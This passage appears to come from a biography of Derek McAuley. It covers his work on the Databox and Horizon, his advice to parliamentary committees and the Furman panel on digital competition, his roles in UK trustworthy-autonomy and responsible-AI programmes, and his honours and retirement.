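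It was also doubtful whether users could judge the requests, because a company may combine even an easily understood weekly total with data from elsewhere. Chaudhry and colleagues conceded that a fully informed decision would require knowing everything the recipient might later learn. Their simplest solution was to release only results too heavily aggregated to be traced to a person. For harder cases they imagined a continuing dialogue between the box and its owner, which they would have to develop and test in people's homes.

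The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) awarded £998,335 to a Databox project, and the team published further papers on the design. Databox does not appear to have become a product that households could buy. Horizon's *Impact Highlights* (2021) described it as solving only part of the problem of making home devices trustworthy. A later project, Defence Against Dark Artefacts, looked for ways to detect devices behaving abnormally and to let householders deal with them.

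A simpler Horizon system that also kept totals and discarded the detail did come into use in 2019. Sensors in Nottingham's parks counted visitors by detecting WiFi signals from their phones. The sensors disguised each phone's identity at once, recorded the number of phones every five minutes and then deleted the identities. The city council used the counts to judge the effect of its spending on parks and to support bids for more money.

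### The Digital Catapult and Unikernel Systems

McAuley spent about a year in 2013 and 2014 as chief innovation officer of the Connected Digital Economy Catapult, later called the Digital Catapult. It belonged to a network of centres that the Technology Strategy Board, a government agency, had created to turn research into commercial products. According to New Electronics' *Data is everywhere, but how can it be useful?*, the Catapult received its funding in September 2013 and began with nine projects.

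In a December 2013 talk, *Getting Creative With The Cloud*, McAuley described how the Catapult ran almost all its own computing on cloud services, leaving only basic functions such as printing in the building. He wondered whether the Catapult could offer small companies its system for building and testing software. He also suggested a similar service for chip designers, who need complex software and, at times, a lot of extra computing power.

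He later took a short sabbatical to help colleagues set up Unikernel Systems, founded in 2015 to commercialise MirageOS and related software. The University of Cambridge's *Making operating systems safer and faster with unikernels* names Anil Madhavapeddy as the team's leader and Richard Mortier as an adviser but does not mention McAuley, so he probably had a supporting role. Docker, an American company, announced in January 2016 that it had bought the start-up. Docker's main product packages applications in containers, which are isolated from one another but share an operating system. That May, Docker (2016) introduced three components under the heading "Improving Docker with Unikernels", as part of its work on versions for Mac and Windows. Those versions still ran Linux containers, so the research reached many users as supporting software, not as a replacement for the conventional operating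 system.

### Koleva and the end of Horizon

Horizon had three main grants from EPSRC. The first, for the hub, ran until 2015. The second, of £4.06 million, paid until 2020 for research on "human data" from phones and wearable devices. In October 2020 EPSRC awarded £4.1 million for a third programme, Trusted Data Driven Products, as part of a £29 million investment in six centres. Its researchers studied goods and services that combine physical and digital elements, including online music festivals and a snack bowl with built-in games that made strangers take turns.

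Boriana Koleva, a specialist in human-computer interaction at Nottingham, directed the third programme. The sources differ on McAuley's title. The University of Nottingham recruited him as director, although Times Higher Education's *Grant winners* (2009) named his colleague Tom Rodden as the winner of the hub's grant. The introduction on Horizon's website calls McAuley co-director. Its text dates from the second programme, but the title may have been changed later. By 2021 Horizon was calling Koleva its "new Director" and McAuley co-director, and Horizon's *Trusted Data-Driven Products* (2024) lists both as directors. McAuley says he retired as director in January 2024, but Koleva had led the main programme for about three years by then.

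Koleva's *About us* says Horizon's funding ran to December 2025, and the third programme was due to finish on 7 December. Horizon's website is now an archive that describes the institute in the past tense. Horizon's *Our Legacy* names the university's Responsible Digital Futures group, under Bernd Stahl, as the successor to its work. The last students from the doctoral centre are due to graduate in 2029.

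## Public advice, national AI programmes, honours and retirement

While he was at Horizon, McAuley advised Parliament and the government, first on personal data and then on the power of the companies that collect it. In the same years he helped lead a national programme on autonomous systems.

### Social media data, 2014

In February 2014 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the live analysis of social media data. According to UK Parliament's *Social media data and real time analytics* (2014), the committee asked how the country could benefit, what the obstacles and ethical concerns were, and whether British data law was fit for purpose.

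McAuley published Horizon's written evidence as *Ethics and social media*, thanking Gilad Rosner for research and Lilian Edwards for comments. Horizon argued that public posts are not free for any use, because people post to chat, shop or entertain one another, and a government that analyses their posts without consent ignores that context. It wanted government researchers to follow the same ethical rules as academics, including anonymising the data and having outside experts review their methods. It warned that age checks on social media were so weak that any large collection of posts might include some by children. It added that the opportunity to analyse public posts might be brief, because users were already moving from open services to more private ones such as WhatsApp.

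Horizon also listed gaps in British law. Companies had no general duty to report data breaches, and people had no right to withdraw consent. Location data had no special protection, although a month of it from a phone can show whether the owner has visited a clinic or a political rally.

McAuley gave oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 23 June 2014, alongside Nigel Shadbolt of Southampton and David De Roure of Oxford (*Oral evidence*, 2014). The MP Jim Dowd complained that a torch app had demanded his location. McAuley agreed that the app did not need it, but explained that the law let a company take what it wanted once the user had consented. He suggested a voluntary "kitemark", named after the British quality symbol, for companies that met a higher standard, much as an organic label goes beyond the basic rules on food. Companies would use standard contracts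 and simple icons to explain what they did with data, and outside auditors would check that they kept their word.

He also told the MPs that much of the analysis could run on a person's own device. A fitness company could ask for the number of miles someone had walked and leave the detailed record on the device. A year later, he and his colleagues proposed the Databox, based on the same principle.

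To show that companies would accept audits, McAuley cited an online consultation by a working group he chaired for the Information Economy Council. He first said that 60 per cent of respondents would support outside audits of their privacy policies, and a few minutes later that 70 per cent thought third-party regulation would be a good thing. These may have been answers to different questions. The respondents had chosen to take part, so both figures are weak evidence of what companies in general wanted.

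The working group recommended a voluntary code of conduct and a kitemark. According to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Shaping policy at the House of Commons*, the committee's report of November 2014 also favoured a kitemark, and eight of its twelve conclusions and recommendations concerned personal information. McAuley's evidence probably contributed, but the MPs had other reasons for concern. When Parliament announced the report, the committee's chair, Andrew Miller, cited Facebook's experiment with its users' emotions. A voluntary scheme is limited, however, because the maker of an app like Dowd's has little reason to join.

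### Online platforms, 2015 to 2016

The Lords inquiry concerned online platforms, which are businesses such as search engines, marketplaces and social networks that bring different groups of users together. The European Commission was considering whether platforms needed new regulation, and the House of Lords European Union Committee examined the same question. The committee appointed McAuley and Richard Feasey, a consultant on telecommunications regulation, as its two specialist advisers. Advisers help a committee interpret the evidence, but its members decide what to recommend.

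The House of Lords European Union Committee's *Online Platforms and the Digital Single Market* (2016) drew on 85 written responses and 20 sessions of oral evidence. The committee accepted that platforms can become very powerful through network effects, where each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. A hotel may then have no real choice but to deal with the leading booking site. But the committee thought a new invention could displace a leading platform more easily than it could displace something like a telephone network. It therefore advised against a special regime for platforms and preferred case-by-case enforcement of competition law.

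They did want that enforcement to be faster, because a small competitor may fail long before a case ends. They asked competition authorities to use interim measures, which restrain a company during an investigation, more often. They also proposed a privacy seal with grades, like the traffic-light labels on food, so that companies would compete on privacy instead of just complying with the law. The seal resembled the kitemark McAuley had described to MPs, though many others proposed such labels too.

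The committee published its report in April 2016, two months before Britain voted to leave the European Union. It addressed many of its recommendations to the Commission. In Hansard's *Online Platforms and the Digital Single Market (EUC Report)* (2016), Lord Whitty, who had chaired the inquiry, conceded that many of the recommendations dealt with a situation that was unlikely to exist any longer.

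### The Furman panel, 2018 to 2019

In September 2018 the Chancellor of the Exchequer set up a panel to consider how competition policy should respond to the digital economy. Its chair was Jason Furman, a Harvard professor who had been President Obama's chief economic adviser. The other members, according to the government's page *Digital Competition Expert Panel*, were Diane Coyle, Amelia Fletcher, Philip Marsden and McAuley. McAuley was the panel's computer scientist, and the others specialised in economics, competition policy and law.

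The panel published *Unlocking Digital Competition* in March 2019. Its members concluded that network effects and the advantages of holding a lot of data can "tip" a market towards a single lasting winner. Unlike the Lords committee, they recommended special rules for the most powerful platforms. A new digital markets unit would

- enforce a code of conduct for those platforms;
- help people to move their data between services, and promote open standards that let competing services work together;
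- open some of the data held by large companies to competitors.

The first of these would set rules in advance, whereas ordinary competition law punishes abuses after they happen. The proposals on data were close to McAuley's own research, but the panel's joint report does not attribute ideas to individual members.

The panel also wanted tougher control of mergers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, normally blocks a merger only if it is more likely than not to reduce competition substantially. The panel proposed a "balance of harms" test, which would also take account of how large the harm might be. For example, a dominant platform might want to buy a start-up that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a serious rival. Competition between the two would be worth £1 billion to consumers if the start-up became a rival, while the merger would bring them £100 million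 in benefits if it did not. Under the existing test the CMA would probably allow the merger, because the start-up will probably not become a serious rival. Under the proposed test the CMA would block it, because the expected loss of £300 million is larger than the expected gain of £70 million.

The CMA's chief executive replied eight days after publication. In *Digital Competition Expert Panel recommendations*, Coscelli (2019) strongly welcomed the report and agreed that enforcement alone was no longer enough. The CMA had used its existing powers to create Open Banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other companies. But those powers did not allow it to supervise a market continuously and adjust the rules as technology changed, so Coscelli thought the new unit would probably need its own legislation. He also supported requiring certain digital companies to tell the CMA about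 all their acquisitions.

He was much less keen on the balance of harms test. He admitted that the CMA's predecessors had not fully considered important evidence in some cases, such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram, but he believed that existing law was adequate. He also thought the new test would be hard to apply transparently and might catch far more mergers than the panel expected. His doubts are understandable, because the decision in the example above depends entirely on the 30 per cent and the £1 billion, and nobody can measure either reliably.

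The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 put the panel's central idea into law. It allows the CMA to give a company "strategic market status" and set rules for its conduct, and it requires such companies to report their larger acquisitions. It does not include the balance-of-harms test. In October 2025 the CMA gave the status to Google for search, and to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, each for five years.

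The panel was one of several influences on the Act. McAuley writes on his website that the report "seems to have added to the avalanche of activities" on regulating platforms.

### Connected devices, 2022

In 2022 the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee held an inquiry, "Connected tech: smart or sinister?", into how smart devices were changing homes, workplaces and cities, who might benefit or be at risk, how to encourage safe design, and whether the law was adequate. In *Response to Call for Evidence* (2022), McAuley, Crabtree, Anna-Maria Piskopani, Jiahong Chen and Lachlan Urquhart drew on several years of joint research at Horizon.

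McAuley and his colleagues' main technical argument was that devices should depend less on distant cloud services. A device that works over the home network can keep most of its data in the house and still works when the broadband fails. They particularly criticised smart smoke and intruder alarms that need mains power and a cloud service to raise the alarm, which they said did not comply with British Standards. They recommended the Databox, their own design, and pointed to Matter, a new industry standard that lets devices from different manufacturers work together locally. Matter was the stronger evidence that the approach was commercially realistic, since manufacturers were developing it themselves.

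McAuley and colleagues thought the first legal step was to enforce existing rules. They also raised a problem that data protection law, written mainly with businesses in mind, had not settled. A householder who installs a doorbell camera may have legal duties towards the visitors it records, but the manufacturer decides how the camera stores and shares the pictures. They wanted each side's responsibilities to be clearer, and manufacturers to give householders the tools to meet theirs.

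In 2014 McAuley had suggested a voluntary mark. The 2022 text still supported labels but also called for compulsory minimum standards of password protection, authentication and encryption on every internet-connected device sold in Britain. It welcomed a bill then before Parliament that dealt with default passwords and telling buyers how long a device would receive updates. It opposed proposals to weaken data protection law by removing the duty to assess the risks of a new use of data in advance.

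### The national AI programmes

By then McAuley was also deputy director of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub. Autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles and some robots, act with little or no direct human control. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, paid for a £33 million programme to study how to make them safe and acceptable. The universities of Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London ran the hub, which coordinated six research groups, or "nodes", including one on governance and regulation.

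The University of Southampton describes the aim as systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". People may distrust a safe system or rely on a dangerous one. McAuley had worked on a similar question during the pandemic, when he co-wrote two papers on public trust in the NHS COVID-19 contact-tracing app. His day-to-day work at the hub is unclear. Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton still used the title of hub director in 2026, but the hub's listed publications stop in 2025, and it is unclear whether it still has its own research programme.

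Ramchurn also leads Responsible AI UK, a larger UKRI programme that began in May 2023. It funds research on the safe and fair use of artificial intelligence, develops training, and advises the government and the public. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives the programme's funding as £31 million over five years, while Ramchurn (2025), in *Responsible Ai UK*, gives £35 million. By May 2025 the programme had committed more than £17 million to projects. The three largest projects deal with AI in law enforcement, tools that let people without technical training audit AI systems, and the limits of language models in medicine and law.

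The programme is still running in 2026. Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report* (2025) set out plans for a meeting on AI in critical national infrastructure and for trials of responsible AI in health care.

McAuley's part in it is less clear. Ramchurn's slides from 29 May 2025 list him among the team's 16 members but don't give his role. By May 2026 the leadership page of Responsible AI UK listed the other 15 but not him. He may have left, or continued in a role too small for that page. Even the 2025 listing may be out of date, because some of the slides' notes refer to events in early 2025 as still to come.

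### Honours

McAuley became a Fellow of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering in September 2022. Existing fellows elect new ones for exceptional contributions to engineering, which can include research, business leadership and advice to government. That year they elected 72 people, 60 of them as ordinary fellows, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham digital economy professor elected to Royal Academy of Engineering* (2022). McAuley thanked his many colleagues "in both industry and academia".

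The Royal Academy of Engineering commended him for turning research into innovation and business value, and for bringing industry's insight to research. It also mentioned his work on responsible innovation and regulation. Its description of his career as "principally in industry" is wrong if it refers to time, because he spent less than 12 years in companies and about 22 in university posts at Cambridge, Glasgow and Nottingham. The description is easier to defend as a judgement of where he had most influence, though the academy did not name the widely used systems it credited him with shaping.

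He is also a Fellow of the British Computer Society, Britain's professional body for computing. Fellowship is its senior grade of membership, for people with an established record in the field, and is less selective than election to the academy.

McAuley's membership of the UK Computing Research Committee is more a working role than an honour. The committee, an expert panel of the British Computer Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology, advises on policy that affects computing research. David Robertson of Edinburgh represented it at the 2014 hearing where McAuley gave evidence. Robertson discussed the committee's criticism of Care.data, a plan to collect NHS patients' records that it considered "out of step with public opinion".

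### Retirement

McAuley has been an emeritus professor since he retired in January 2024. On his website, he says that he continues to work as a freelancer with the TAS Hub, Responsible AI UK and other projects. The page is undated, so this may have changed.

The latest publication on his list is a 2024 conference paper, written with five colleagues, on trustworthy tools for extracting data from mobile phones. A late 2023 paper applied differential privacy to fraud prevention. The list has nothing from 2025 or 2026, although he says he updates it mostly from what Google and Microsoft have found about him. The latest dated sign of his professional activity is therefore his inclusion in Ramchurn's slides of May 2025.

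Many profiles of McAuley are out of date. Wikipedia still lists him as professor of digital economy and director of Horizon, and the University of Nottingham's announcement of his fellowship, which is still online, gives the same two posts. He held both when the university published it in 2022.
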